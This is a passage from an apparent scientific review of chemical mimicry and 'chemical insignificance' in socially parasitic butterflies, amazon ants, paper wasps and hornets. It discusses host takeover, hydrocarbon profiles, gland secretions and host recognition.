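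The disguise that fools the first ant can also put the caterpillar in the wrong nest. In the Spanish populations, about three-quarters of the caterpillars went to ants with which none survived. Females don't limit their egg-laying to plants near *M. schencki*, which could prevent these losses. Even a caterpillar in a suitable nest may change hosts. *Host Ant Change of a Socially Parasitic Butterfly* describes how *M. alcon* can end up with a different ant when another colony takes over the nest.

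Large blue populations do not always depend on a single ant species. In Poland, about a quarter of the butterflies came from nests of a second ant whose chemical profile resembles that of the main host. Some caterpillars in central Europe carry compounds specific to each of two local hosts before adoption, which may allow them to live with either. *Host specificity pattern and chemical deception in a social parasite of ants*, which covers six populations and seven *Myrmica* species, found that the range of usable hosts varied between sites in line with the chemical similarities between caterpillars and ants. Compounds that match one ant could give the caterpillar away to another, but it is hard to say how much a mixed profile reduces a caterpillar's chances in any one host's nest.

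A caterpillar that passes as an ant larva also faces the dangers that ant larvae face. *The effect of queen ants on the survival of Maculinea arion larvae* reports that *M. arion* caterpillars died nearly three times as often in nests with a queen as in nests without one. When a queen is present, *Myrmica* workers attack large larvae that would otherwise develop into new queens. The caterpillars grow through the same range of sizes in roughly their first ten days in the nest, when workers usually attack them. The workers may kill the caterpillars because they mistake them for their own larvae.

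A butterfly that depends on a particular ant also depends on that ant's habitat. Thomas and colleagues measured the grass around gentians in the Pyrenees and found *M. schencki* in grass averaging 6.2 centimetres high and *M. sabuleti* in grass averaging 7.6. The two other *Myrmica* species that adopted caterpillars there lived in turf about 18 centimetres high. Conservationists restored *M. arion* to Britain by managing grassland for *M. sabuleti*, and the same management should help *M. rebeli* in south-eastern Poland. Thomas and colleagues warn that it would drive the local populations in Spain extinct, although the butterflies in the two regions look the same and the genetic markers then in use could not tell them apart.

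## Amazon ants: a queen who enters almost odourless and leaves the fight smelling like her victim

Amazon ants, the genus *Polyergus*, depend on captive workers of the related genus *Formica* for food, brood care and nest upkeep. Like other slave-makers, a young *Polyergus* queen starts her colony by taking over a host nest and killing its queen. The queen of the European Amazon ant, *P. rufescens*, arrives with almost no hydrocarbons and acquires her hosts' profile once she is inside, whereas a large blue caterpillar already carries host-like compounds when an ant picks it up.

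### Fighting a way in

A newly mated queen often finds a host nest by following workers on a slave raid. Mori, D'Ettorre and Le Moli (1995) point out in *Host nest usurpation and colony foundation in the European amazon ant* that the raid leads her to a colony that has just lost brood, is in disorder and probably smells of *Polyergus* already. According to Johnson (2002), the raiders have nearly finished and are heading home by the time she enters.

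The rest happens underground, so Mori and colleagues staged takeovers in 28 artificial nests, each with about 200 *Formica* workers and 100 larvae and pupae. Half the nests contained *F. cunicularia*, the slave species in the queens' home colonies, and half contained *F. rufibarbis*, another potential host. The researchers collected *P. rufescens* queens during raids near Parma, Italy, and put one in each nest's foraging area.

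The *F. cunicularia* workers soon became alarmed. They ran about, attacked the intruder and began carrying their brood out of its chamber. The intruder fled at first, then fought back in short, violent bouts in which workers lost legs and antennae, though the researchers never saw an injury on her. When she reached the resident queen, she pounced and bit her, usually curling the tip of her abdomen towards the resident. Workers crowded in and bit indiscriminately at one another, the intruder and their own queen. In the successful takeovers, the resident queen died within minutes of this attack, on average an hour and a half after the trial began.

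The workers took much longer to accept the new queen. They began to alternate attacks with grooming, and many hours passed before she stood on the brood with workers gathered around her.

| Host species | Resident queen | Successful takeovers | Average time to adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F. cunicularia* | present | 6 of 7 | 20 h 50 min |
| *F. cunicularia* | absent | 6 of 7 | 28 h 57 min |
| *F. rufibarbis* | present | 0 of 7 | none adopted |
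| *F. rufibarbis* | absent | 1 of 7 | 72 h |

The *F. rufibarbis* workers killed all the other intruders within a day. Only one intruder reached a resident queen of that species, who attacked her. The researchers also saw *F. rufibarbis* workers in the field kill *P. rufescens* scouts near their nests and drive off some raiding columns. The success rates with *F. cunicularia* may be higher than in nature because a nest with 200 workers has few defenders, but the difference between the two hosts is large.

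### Almost nothing on the cuticle

In *Camouflage chimique chez la reine de Polyergus rufescens lors de la fondation*, Errard and D'Ettorre (1998) extracted and analysed the surface compounds of 17 unmated and 14 mated *P. rufescens* queens that had not yet entered a host nest, and of eight that *F. cunicularia* workers had adopted five days earlier. They did the same for eight undisturbed *F. cunicularia* queens and ten that an intruder had killed.

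The heads of young *P. rufescens* queens yielded fatty acids but only traces of hydrocarbons, whether or not the queens had mated. Five days after adoption, the queens carried many hydrocarbons, which also occurred on undisturbed *F. cunicularia* queens. These results show that a young queen carries very little hydrocarbon, but Errard and D'Ettorre report each of 52 compounds as a percentage of the total rather than as a weight, so we can't tell whether she carries more or less than a callow of the same size.

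They suggest that the queen has not yet begun to make hydrocarbons, or makes very few, and that she stays in this state longer than a young worker does. She would need to, because she must mate and find a nest before having so few hydrocarbons can help her. The trait may have evolved before parasitism. Lenoir and colleagues note that unmated queens of *Cataglyphis niger*, which is not a parasite, make very little hydrocarbon for up to 120 days after they emerge. But this is not a general rule among young ant queens, since winged queens of *Camponotus vagus* and *Lasius emarginatus* have normal profiles before their mating flight.

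Workers attacked the intruding queen in Mori and colleagues' nests, so they were reacting to something. They may have detected the traces of hydrocarbon or the fatty acids, or noticed the absence of cues that a nestmate should have. They may also have been responding to a large ant that ran and bit. Lenoir and colleagues claim only that having so few hydrocarbons keeps the queen from provoking excessive aggression. To test this directly, researchers could coat some young queens with the hydrocarbons of a foreign colony and see whether workers attack them more fiercely than uncoated ones. Neither the takeover trials nor the chemical analysis made that comparison.

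The deaths in *F. rufibarbis* nests also show that being almost odourless is not enough to get a queen adopted. Queens from the same area and season, presumably with equally little odour, entered both kinds of nest, but *F. rufibarbis* nearly always killed them, while the other host usually adopted them.

Newly mated queens of *Polyergus breviceps*, a North American Amazon ant, are less bare and have a hydrocarbon profile of their own, according to *Changes in the cuticular hydrocarbon profile of the slave-maker ant queen* (Johnson, Vander Meer and Lavine, 2001). This profile differs from those of queens of both their *Formica* host species and consists mainly of linear alkanes, which seem to matter less in recognition than other hydrocarbons. A *P. breviceps* queen might therefore carry a fair amount of hydrocarbon but few recognition cues, which would still be chemical insignificance in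 the broad sense. To confirm this, researchers would have to test how her own hosts respond to linear alkanes.

The Japanese species *P. samurai* may be closer to *P. rufescens*. Lenoir and colleagues cite Yamaoka's finding that the ants produce little or no species-specific hydrocarbon profile and obtain hydrocarbons from their *F. japonica* slaves.

### A secretion that stops the biting

The queen also uses a secretion from her Dufour's gland, which is greatly enlarged and lies near the tip of the abdomen. In *P. rufescens* queens, about 80 per cent of this secretion is decyl butanoate, an ester (a compound formed from an acid and an alcohol). Researchers agree that the secretion reduces attacks but disagree about why.

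The secretion may appease workers, as Topoff and co-workers proposed for *P. breviceps*. Mori, Grasso and Visicchio (2000), in *Colony founding in Polyergus rufescens*, interpreted the European species in the same way. They found that the secretion drastically lowered the number of open attacks by *F. cunicularia* workers on intruders. The secretion may instead repel workers, which would also reduce attacks. What workers do next should distinguish the two explanations, because a calmed worker can stay close to the source, while a repelled one should move away or refuse to approach.

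D'Ettorre's group tested this with synthetic compounds, according to Lenoir and colleagues. A mixture imitating the queen's secretion reduced aggression in *F. cunicularia* workers, as the natural secretion had. But even starving workers refused to drink from a honey droplet treated with decyl butanoate, which a merely calming substance probably would not cause.

Tsuneoka and Akino (2009), in *Repellent effect on host Formica workers of queen Dufour's gland secretion*, ran a broader set of tests with *P. samurai* and its host, *F. japonica*. Workers attacked an intruding ant less when it carried an extract of the queen's Dufour's gland. They also backed away from a glass dummy treated with the extract and took longer to cross a treated barrier. *F. japonica* workers treated with the extract made their own nestmates back away more often. The dummy and barrier tests are the most informative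 because workers avoided the extract even on objects that could not provoke an attack by moving or fighting.

The evidence therefore favours repulsion, at least for these two species, but one observation fits appeasement better. Late in a takeover, *P. rufescens* queens moved their abdomens rapidly up and down, and Mori and colleagues thought in 1995 that this attracted and calmed the workers. Their study included no chemical analysis, so the queens may have been releasing a different secretion, or none.

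The queen also applies the secretion to her victim. Tsuneoka and Akino found that the chemicals left on the bodies of killed *F. japonica* queens were almost identical to the contents of the parasite's gland. Errard and D'Ettorre had already noticed that killed *F. cunicularia* queens had a different profile from undisturbed ones, and suspected that the attacker sprayed them with something that disrupts recognition. This could help explain why workers in the staged takeovers bit their own queen. It would also keep the workers away during the few minutes the intruder takes to kill her.

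A queen can't keep repelling the workers that have to groom and feed her. In *P. breviceps*, her Dufour's gland shrinks soon after the workers adopt her. Raiding workers of *P. rufescens* also have esters in this gland, but the main one is octadecyl butanoate, which has a longer chain. Their secretion seems to be a weaker repellent and has little effect on the hosts' aggression.

### The dead queen's hydrocarbons

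The *Polyergus* queen bites the resident queen repeatedly, then licks her body extensively. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that she takes up hydrocarbons into her postpharyngeal gland and later spreads them over herself by grooming. Some may also rub off directly while the two queens grapple.

The best evidence for a transfer comes from *P. breviceps*, whose workers can enslave either of two *Formica* species at the site that Johnson and colleagues studied. After an attack, the queen's profile was virtually identical to that of a queen of her victim's species. Alkanes with one or two methyl branches had replaced her linear alkanes. The parasite's own synthesis is hard to reconcile with a change that depends on the victim's species, since she would have to identify the species and make the right compounds soon afterwards. The hosts' behaviour changes at the same point, with workers starting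 to groom the queen only when she has stopped attacking. The new odour may be the reason, but it could also be that an ant that has stopped biting is easier to approach.

Experiments without a resident queen can partly separate these possibilities. In trials by Topoff's group, workers in queenless colonies nearly always killed intruding *P. breviceps* queens, as expected if the intruder needs a dead queen's hydrocarbons. But *P. rufescens* queens were adopted in six of seven such colonies. The workers seemed even more aggressive than in colonies with a queen, and adoption took about eight hours longer on average, though that difference was not significant with so few trials. For this species, contact with a host queen seems at most to make adoption easier.

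Mori and colleagues proposed that host workers can also supply the odour. During the fights, *P. rufescens* queens stood motionless on injured or dead workers or carried them in their jaws, and either behaviour would bring the two cuticles into contact. Workers that groom an accepted queen would add more of the odour.

Errard and D'Ettorre grouped the ants by the similarity of their whole chemical profiles. Adopted *P. rufescens* queens fell in with *F. cunicularia* queens, apart from *F. cunicularia* workers, as would be expected if they had taken their odour from the queen they killed. But *P. rufescens* workers from mixed colonies fell into the same group, and those workers grow up after the host queen is dead and can't have licked her. Resemblance to host queens can thus arise in some other way in this species, perhaps because *P. rufescens* retains or produces only some of the compounds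 it picks up. The adopted queens also had ample time to acquire hydrocarbons from workers, since they were analysed five days after adoption. The *P. breviceps* results, from queens that had just attacked, are better evidence that a victim's odour passes to her killer.

The queen is thus chemically insignificant at first, most clearly in *P. rufescens*, and later becomes a mimic by acquiring her victim's odour. Having little odour of her own may also help with the mimicry, since she has little to lose or mask.

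The disguise does not guarantee lasting acceptance. One *P. rufescens* queen in Mori and colleagues' nests laid eggs, overwintered and lived with her hosts for about a year before the workers attacked and killed her for no obvious reason.

### Workers that take on their nurses' odour

The queen's first workers emerge among adult *Formica* that grew up before she arrived, so their hosts' templates contain no *Polyergus* odour. In Mori and colleagues' nests, the *P. rufescens* callows emerged in October, about two months after the first eggs, and the hosts accepted them as members of the colony.

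D'Ettorre, Mondy and colleagues (2002), in *Blending in with the crowd*, studied this stage by giving *P. rufescens* cocoons to groups of workers from four potential host species of *Formica*. They describe the slave-makers' signature as flexible. Lenoir and colleagues report an earlier experiment by D'Ettorre in which all the cocoons came from a single *P. rufescens* colony, and the emerging workers' profiles corresponded to those of whichever *Formica* species had reared them. Inherited differences between colonies therefore can't explain the result.

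Much of this flexibility probably comes from contact, as in any newly emerged ant. But the slaves that nurse the slave-makers may also influence the hydrocarbons the slave-makers produce. In *Regulation of cuticular and postpharyngeal hydrocarbons in the slave-making ant Polyergus rufescens*, Bonavita-Cougourdan, Provost and colleagues (2004) compared *P. rufescens* ants reared alone with those reared with *F. rufibarbis* slaves, and concluded that close contact with the slaves affects hydrocarbon synthesis. If so, the workers' resemblance to their hosts comes partly from hydrocarbons they make themselves, not only from those they pick up by contact.

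Callows may have another way to win over their nurses. Lenoir and colleagues mention that young *P. rufescens* workers seem to produce a secretion that *Formica* workers find very attractive and take from the tip of the callow's abdomen. This might bring the nurses into closer contact with the callows and speed up the exchange of odours.

Workers of *P. breviceps* do not resemble their slaves nearly as closely. Torres and Tsutsui (2016), in *The Effect of Social Parasitism by Polyergus breviceps on the Nestmate Recognition*, compared them with enslaved *F. altipetens* in Arizona. Of about 55 compounds on the slave-makers, 39 were absent from the *Formica* profile or present only in tiny amounts. The slave-makers carried at least twice as many compounds as the slaves. The two species still live together peacefully, so a close match can't be necessary in an established colony.

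The likely reason is that the slaves emerged from stolen pupae in a nest full of *Polyergus* and learned the slave-makers' odour there. A founding queen can't rely on this because the workers she meets are already adults. Taking on the hosts' odour therefore matters much more for her, and perhaps for her first daughters, than for a worker in a colony that has been raiding for years.

### What enslavement does to the hosts' discrimination

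A *P. breviceps* colony raids several *Formica* colonies each year, so its slaves come from different families and grow up with more kinds of odour than they would have in their home colonies. Torres and Tsutsui tested whether this affects how well the slaves distinguish nestmates from strangers. They sampled 19 *F. altipetens* workers from each of 20 colonies, ten of *P. breviceps* and ten free-living.

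The enslaved *Formica* workers were much more diverse genetically than workers in free colonies. At 11 variable sites in the genome, they had on average 4.5 gene variants per site in each colony, against 2.5 in free colonies. The difference in chemical diversity was smaller. All the workers had the same 14 major compounds, but the proportions varied more among enslaved workers (a distance of 0.091 from the colony average, against 0.076 in free colonies, p = 0.04).

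The enslaved workers also carried more compounds, about 53 on average against 40 for the free ones. Some of the extra compounds may have rubbed off from the slave-makers. Torres and Tsutsui could analyse only profiles strong enough to measure reliably, which left 146 of the 190 enslaved workers and 180 of the 190 free ones. The enslaved sample may therefore be missing more of the faintly scented ants, which would tend to raise its average compound count.

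For the behavioural tests, the researchers put three workers from an enslaved or a free colony into a neutral arena with three workers from a foreign free colony, and watched for three minutes. The foreign colony was either a neighbour less than 40 metres away or more than 150 metres away, beyond the range of raids. The observer watched 240 trials without knowing which kind of pairing was in the arena. Aggression broke out in about 80 per cent of them, and never in the control trials between nestmates. The enslaved workers were less often the attackers (p = 0.0003).

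One of several explanations Torres and Tsutsui consider is that the slaves' templates may have broadened to include the odours of all the colonies represented in the nest. In that case, slaves should be particularly tolerant of neighbours, because some of their nestmates came from those colonies or related ones. Slaves did attack neighbours less often than ants from far away, while free workers showed the opposite tendency, but the evidence for this contrast was borderline (p = 0.057).

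Slaves were also less aggressive towards ants from distant colonies, whose odours they could hardly have learned. A broader template does not easily explain this, so Torres and Tsutsui suggest that the slaves' acceptance threshold has risen as well. In a nest where odours vary so much, a worker with a low threshold would keep attacking members of its own colony. Slaves also have little to gain from keeping strangers out, since they are defending another species' queen and brood, and may be less inclined to fight.

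The scoring allows another interpretation. The researchers recorded which side started each fight and counted a slave as unaggressive if a stranger attacked it first. If slaves have a richer mixture of foreign cues, free workers may detect them sooner and strike first, even if the slaves are no worse at detecting strangers. However, Torres and Tsutsui report that slaves often failed to fight back, which suggests that their own behaviour had changed too. Habersetzer found a similar imbalance in Europe, where free *F. rufibarbis* workers always started the fights with *F. rufibarbis* enslaved by *P. rufescens*.

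The difference may also have existed before the raids. *P. breviceps* may choose milder colonies to raid, or succeed more often against them, so that its slaves come from less aggressive families. Rearing some pupae from a single *Formica* nest with *P. breviceps* and the others with their own colony would remove this family difference. If the sisters reared by the slave-makers still attacked strangers less often, living in the mixed colony would be the more likely cause.

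## Paper wasps and hornets: low amounts, uninformative compounds and a changing profile

The measurements from young *Polyergus rufescens* queens are percentages, but for some parasitic paper wasps researchers have tracked both the amounts and the proportions of compounds through the season. Three species of the genus *Polistes* have no workers and can reproduce only in the nests of other *Polistes*. Their females live among the hosts for weeks or months, so a sparse coat of surface compounds has to work for much longer than it would in a single raid or fight.

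In the Alps, *Polistes atrimandibularis* has only one host, *P. biglumis*. According to *Nest signature changes throughout colony cycle and after social parasite invasion*, a *P. biglumis* foundress starts her nest alone in late May or early June and is the only adult on it for about 40 days. The parasite enters during this period. She subdues the foundress with little violence and without killing her, suppresses her reproduction and lives beside her until the end of the summer. The foundress, and later most of her daughters, rear the parasite's young.

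### A thief and a lodger

The velvet ant *Mutilla europaea*, which is a wasp despite its name, also enters *P. biglumis* nests. In *Cleptoparasites, social parasites and a common host*, Uboni, Bagnères and colleagues (2012) class it as a cleptoparasite, an animal that sneaks into a nest to steal food. They compared its hydrocarbons with those of the host and of *P. atrimandibularis* before and after invasion.

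Neither the velvet ant nor the parasite before invasion had a hydrocarbon profile like the host's. According to *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects*, both carried about 20 per cent as much hydrocarbon as the host. Branched alkanes also made up a smaller share of their hydrocarbons. After invasion, the parasite had as large a share of branched alkanes as the host, and her whole profile resembled the host's.

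Uboni and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two species live. The velvet ant only has to avoid a violent reaction while it is in the nest, whereas the parasite needs the colony to accept her as a member. This explanation is plausible, but they studied only one species of each kind. The velvet ant may also carry little hydrocarbon for reasons unrelated to wasp nests. Comparing it with related wasps that never enter such nests would show whether its low amount is unusual.

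Both intruders also carry a larger share of alkenes than the host. Alkenes make up less than 0.5 per cent of the *P. biglumis* profile, according to Lorenzi, Azzani and Bagnères (2014) in *Evolutionary consequences of deception*, so they are practically foreign to the colony. A low total amount of surface compounds means less of each one, and may bring the foreign ones close to the level that hosts ignore. In the related *P. dominula*, foundresses reacted no more to a lure with a third of one wasp's surface extract than to solvent alone.

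*P. biglumis* foundresses nevertheless recognise and attack invading parasites. In *The result of an arms race*, a review of the *Polistes* parasites, Lorenzi (2006) suggests that the parasite's low amount of hydrocarbons only moderates the attack, and that a wasp would need even less to be chemically undetectable. The foundress may also be reacting to the sight or touch of the intruder.

### A profile that changes with the season

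*Chemical Usurpation of a Nest by Paper Wasp Parasites* (Bagnères, Lorenzi and colleagues, 1996) described how the profile of the *P. atrimandibularis* female changes after she enters the nest. A conference abstract by Bagnères and colleagues on this work divides the season into steps. The table combines these steps with the amounts in Lorenzi's review, which cover only three points in the season.

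| Time | Parasite's profile | Amount relative to host |
|---|---|---|
| At invasion | mainly alkenes, with few linear or branched alkanes | 22% |
| Hours to days later | alkenes decline, but profile still differs from the host's | no figure |
| About one month later | indistinguishable from the host foundress's | 58% |
| When the parasite's offspring emerge | alkenes reappear; profile between the parasite's original one and the host's | no figure |
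| About three months after invasion | back to the original profile; the parasite dies soon afterwards | 290% |

The parasite takes control of the nest before her chemical profile closely matches the foundress's, so the match can't be what allows her to dominate the foundress. Bagnères and colleagues think it mainly serves to deceive the foundress's daughters, who begin to emerge about a month after the invasion. If the daughters can't distinguish the parasite from their mother, they should cooperate with her.

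The timing fits this idea in all three *Polistes* parasites. Their profiles come to match the host's around when host workers emerge, although the interval between invasion and emergence varies. But the same timing could result if the parasite needs several weeks in the nest to change her profile. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by placing parasites in nests only a few days before the first workers emerge, then recording whether workers attack those whose profiles have not yet changed.

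The parasite eventually matches the proportions of compounds in her particular host colony. Lorenzi's review describes field tests in which *P. biglumis* residents accepted their own parasite as a nestmate, while other colonies of the same species rejected her. If she had matched only the species profile, all the colonies should have treated her alike.

Published accounts disagree about whether the parasite's total hydrocarbon rises after invasion. Lorenzi and Bagnères (2002), in *Concealing identity and mimicking hosts*, found that parasites carried three to four times less than hosts. Lorenzi's 2006 review cites that study as evidence of a rise from 22 to 58 per cent of the host's amount, but her later work cites it as evidence of a change in composition without an increase in the total. In both versions, the parasite carries much less than the host for as long as she is rearing brood.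 The disagreement matters mainly for the idea that a bare cuticle helps a parasite take up the colony's odour, which a rising total would support better than a constant one. Lenoir and colleagues also proposed this idea for ants.

The source of the new compounds is also unsettled. The parasite could take them from the nest paper or from the hosts she licks, swallow them with the host eggs and larvae she eats, or make them herself. The alkenes decline on her body and appear on the nest, so she must shed some. She probably also stops making them, since continued production would replace what rubs off.

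Most adult paper wasps do not change in this way. Adult *P. biglumis* keep their own profile even in nests where the parasite has left her alkenes on the paper, and adult *P. dominula* kept theirs when experimenters exposed them to extra hydrocarbons. Newly emerged *P. dominula* do absorb hydrocarbons, and the total amount they carry triples within three days. Lorenzi points out that mature parasites, like these young wasps, have few hydrocarbons and a profile that can still change. Parasitism may therefore have evolved partly by prolonging this early condition, which every paper wasp passes through.

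### Offspring that smell of the parasite

The adult offspring of *P. atrimandibularis* carry parasite-specific compounds, and the males carry large amounts of alkenes. These compounds may help them find mates of their own species. They should also make the offspring detectable to the host workers, yet the colony tolerates them.

Paper wasps learn their colony's odour from the comb, which carries hydrocarbons similar to those of the wasps living on it. A newly emerged wasp forms her template of that odour within about four hours in the species that researchers have tested. A parasite that leaves her own compounds on the comb therefore causes the next generation of host workers to accept insects with her odour as well as insects with the host's.

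Transfers of newly emerged parasite females support this explanation. Any parasitised *P. biglumis* colony accepted them, even one where they had not grown up, but unparasitised colonies rejected them. The young females must have carried enough of the parasite's compounds for hosts to detect, despite having little hydrocarbon overall. When the females were older, only their natal colony accepted them, presumably because they had acquired its odour by then.

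An experiment with another pair of species tested the learning more directly. As described earlier, *P. dominula* workers from nests usurped by *P. nimphus* attacked unfamiliar *P. nimphus* about a third as often as their sisters from control nests did. *Changes in the Hydrocarbon Proportions of Colony Odor* also reports that the hydrocarbons on each nest were relatively similar to those of the last females to occupy it, so the usurpers had changed the paper from which those workers learned. *P. nimphus* usually founds its own nests and only occasionally takes over others, so marking the comb does not require the specialised chemistry of an obligate parasite.

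Lorenzi suggests that marking came first in the evolution of these parasites. Wasps that usurped nests of their own species would have marked the comb, and some would later have absorbed the odour of the colony they had taken. Marking can influence only workers that have not yet emerged. Workers already on the nest at the takeover have learned the old odour and may attack the usurper or destroy her eggs.

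Living with two odours may also make the hosts worse at detecting strangers. Lorenzi's review reports that recognition is less efficient in *P. biglumis* colonies with a parasite. This resembles the reduced aggression of *Formica* slaves living with *Polyergus*, and a broadened template could explain both. A broader template could benefit the parasite, whose own offspring are part of the mixture, but it might also help other intruders enter.

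### Matching within days

*Polistes sulcifer*, a parasite of *P. dominula*, enters host colonies by force. The females are larger than their hosts and have strong mandibles and modified front legs. In some host populations they take over up to half the colonies.

The hosts detect her chemically at this stage. *The chemical basis of host nest detection* describes an experiment in which researchers separated the compounds on unestablished parasites into hydrocarbons and polar compounds, mostly small proteins. They held two pieces of filter paper a centimetre from a *P. dominula* nest, one with an extract and the other with only its solvent. Wasps in 19 colonies spent significantly longer biting the paper with the parasite's hydrocarbons than the solvent control. In 20 trials with the polar extract, they bit it no more than the water control. The filter paper did not move or look like a wasp,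 so the hydrocarbons alone were enough to provoke the biting.

According to Lorenzi's review, her profile begins to change within 90 minutes of invasion, and the main changes are complete at three days, when she differs from the hosts no more than they differ from one another. Turillazzi, Massolo and colleagues (2000), in *Social hackers*, obtained these results by sampling living females before and after usurpation with solid-phase micro-extraction, which collects compounds from an insect's surface without killing it. The change therefore took place in individual wasps. If the researchers had compared parasites killed outside nests with others killed inside them, the difference might have arisen because hosts had eliminated the poor matches. However, the method did not measure the total amount of hydrocarbon.

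The *P. sulcifer* female strokes her abdomen over the comb soon after entering the nest, which could transfer hydrocarbons in both directions. A compound specific to her species, a 29-carbon chain with two methyl branches, declines on her body and appears on the nest. Turillazzi and colleagues suggest that adding this compound to the nest may help the hosts accept her and her offspring. *P. atrimandibularis*, which takes about a month to match its host's hydrocarbon profile, rarely strokes the comb.

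Lorenzi proposes that parasites take longer to match the host's profile when their own differs more from it. *P. atrimandibularis* starts with whole classes of foreign compounds and takes about a month, while *P. sulcifer* starts with one and takes three days. *P. semenowi* starts with no foreign compounds, but researchers did not analyse established females until 15 to 30 days after invasion, so it may have matched its hosts long before then. The other two species are too few to establish the relationship, particularly because they also differ in how often they stroke the nest and how soon they encounter host workers.

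*P. sulcifer* comes to resemble the colony's dominant female as well as the colony in general. *P. dominula* nests often have several foundresses, one of which dominates and lays most of the eggs. The parasite's profile resembled hers even when researchers had removed her before the parasite entered. Nobody has shown that workers respond to a dominant female's profile as a signal, so the resemblance has not been established as mimicry of rank. Dominant *P. dominula* females have more long-chain hydrocarbons than workers, and all three parasites gain such compounds after usurpation, when they also begin to lay eggs. If egg-laying itself changes a wasp's hydrocarbons, the parasite could acquire a dominant profile without copying another wasp's.

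Her polar compounds also became more like the hosts'. Before usurpation, the average chemical distance between a parasite and a host was 14 per cent greater than between two hosts. Ten days after usurpation, it was up to 6 per cent greater. The hosts had ignored these compounds in the biting test, so this resemblance is very unlikely to be a disguise. It may result from living on the same nest and touching the same insects. Some of the hydrocarbon match could arise in the same way, so behavioural tests are needed even when the chemical resemblance is close.

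### Hydrocarbons that hosts do not use

A parasite can carry a normal amount of hydrocarbon and still have few recognition cues. Researchers called this condition chemical transparency in work on *Vespa dybowskii*, a hornet that parasitises colonies of another hornet, *V. simillima*. The parasite's profile is almost entirely linear alkanes and alkenes. Methyl-branched compounds make up less than 1 per cent of it, compared with 41 per cent of the host's profile. *Nestmate Recognition in Social Insects* reports that hornets use these branched compounds as recognition cues, so a host worker would detect hydrocarbons on the parasite but almost nothing that identifies it as a stranger.

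The parasite's eggs have the same kind of profile as its adults. This could protect them from workers that remove foreign eggs, and a female would not have to acquire the colony's odour before laying. Transparency should also work in any colony of the host species, whereas the match that a *Polistes* parasite develops is specific to one colony and would reveal her as foreign in another.

Whether a compound is uninformative depends on the host. The alkenes that *V. simillima* workers apparently ignore are the main recognition cues in the ant *Formica exsecta*, and unparasitised colonies seem to use them to detect newly emerged *P. atrimandibularis* females. A chemical analysis can therefore suggest transparency but can't establish it. The direct test would be to add the host's branched compounds, in the proportions of a foreign colony, to some *V. dybowskii* females and see whether workers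 begin to attack them.

Parasitic larvae may use a similar disguise. *P. sulcifer* larvae have a higher share of linear alkanes than *P. dominula* larvae and lower shares of branched alkanes and alkenes. *P. atrimandibularis* larvae also have more linear alkanes than host larvae. Such profiles could explain why workers don't throw the larvae out, but a lack of cues can't easily explain why *P. dominula* workers care for *P. sulcifer* larvae more than for their own colony's brood. The larvae probably also do or carry something that attracts care.

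### Keeping out of the sun

A wasp with less hydrocarbon on its cuticle should lose more water. Paper wasps are more exposed than ants in an underground nest because their combs are open to the air, and temperatures at *P. biglumis* nests range from about 5°C at night to over 40°C around midday. The parasites also spend the winter higher in the mountains than their hosts do, where the risk of drying out is greater. If water balance alone determined how much hydrocarbon a wasp carries, the parasites should have more than the hosts.

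The change in composition after invasion could make the parasites' coats more or less waterproof. *P. atrimandibularis* loses alkenes, which should make her coat more waterproof, but also loses linear alkanes, which should make it less so. The branched hydrocarbons that replace them have longer chains, which should improve waterproofing. Nobody has measured the combined effect.

Lorenzi (2021), in *Chemically Insignificant Social Parasites Exhibit More Anti-Dehydration Behaviors than Their Hosts*, asked whether the parasites compensate through behaviour. She used 89 hours of video from 45 parasitised *P. biglumis* colonies, recorded in 105 sessions on sunny days between 9 am and 5 pm. The colonies came from two populations more than 600 kilometres apart, one in the French Alps and one in the Italian Apennines. In each colony, Lorenzi compared the single parasite with the single host foundress,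 a close relative of similar size that lived in the same nest and was exposed to the same weather.

She predicted that the parasites would be less active than the foundresses, stay at the nest more and rest more often in the shade behind it, and all three predictions held. Based on the coefficients of her statistical models, a parasite's odds of being active were a little under a quarter of a foundress's (p = 0.001). Its odds of being at the nest were about 45 times higher (p < 0.0001), though with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 9 to 240 times. A resting parasite's odds of being on the sunny front rather than the shaded back were about a thirteenth of a resting foundress's (p = 0.004).

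Lorenzi also predicted that the parasites would gain water by receiving more regurgitated liquid than they gave. The parasites seldom took part in such exchanges, but foundresses offered them drops more often than they offered drops to foundresses. The printed statistics for this comparison are identical to those for resting place, which looks like a copying error, so the strength of this result is uncertain.

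The parasite's rank could also explain most of these differences. She is the dominant female in the colony, and dominant paper wasps typically do little, forage little and receive more liquid than they give. Her resting place is harder to explain by rank. Dominant *Polistes* females usually rest on the front of the comb, often at its centre, whereas the parasites rested behind it. Lorenzi takes this as a sign that the need to save water can influence a parasite's behaviour more than her rank does.

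Resting behind the nest might also keep the parasite away from host wasps that could detect her. All the recordings came from sunny days. Recordings on cool or cloudy days could help separate the two explanations, since a parasite avoiding the sun should then return to the front, while one avoiding her hosts should stay behind. If the parasites were avoiding heat, the difference between parasite and host should also be largest around midday. Lorenzi let this difference vary with time of day in her preliminary models, but she reports no such effect.

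A *P. atrimandibularis* female has the least hydrocarbon relative to her hosts when she arrives at their nest, after leaving her winter quarters and searching the mountainside. Her low amount therefore can't result from a sheltered life in the colony. Shelter could otherwise explain it, because insects that work outside the nest often carry more hydrocarbon than those that stay inside, and a parasite that rests in the shade might need less and so make less.

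The study did not measure water loss, so it can't show that the behaviour keeps the parasites from drying out. They may also be protected in other ways. *Polistes* parasites have a thicker cuticle than their hosts, and fruit flies bred in dry conditions in experiments have come to store more water, lose it more slowly or tolerate a greater loss. Lorenzi chose observation partly because *P. atrimandibularis* is rare, and experiments with heat and dry air could endanger its small populations.

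### Do the hosts carry a surplus?

The argument about dehydration assumes that a wasp needs roughly as much hydrocarbon as the host carries. Lorenzi and d'Ettorre consider a rival hypothesis, "host chemical over-significance", in which hosts may carry more than waterproofing requires because a stronger odour makes nestmates easier to recognise. The parasite's smaller amount would then be normal, and she would have no shortage to make up for.

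They reject this hypothesis partly because making surplus hydrocarbons would probably drain the hosts' resources. The hypothesis also fits poorly with Amazon ants. Young queens of *Polyergus rufescens* have almost no hydrocarbons, while those of *P. breviceps* and *P. samurai* just have less than their hosts. Lorenzi and d'Ettorre can explain all three species as using the same strategy to different degrees, whereas a surplus in the hosts would not explain why *P. rufescens* queens have almost none. They also count the apparently gradual evolution of ant hydrocarbons as evidence against the hypothesis.

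The comparison among Amazon ants is persuasive for *P. rufescens*, since a normal amount for an ant can hardly be close to zero. The argument from the drawbacks of signalling is weaker. Animals often produce signals that have drawbacks when those signals also bring a benefit, and a host that recognises parasites more reliably could gain a great deal.

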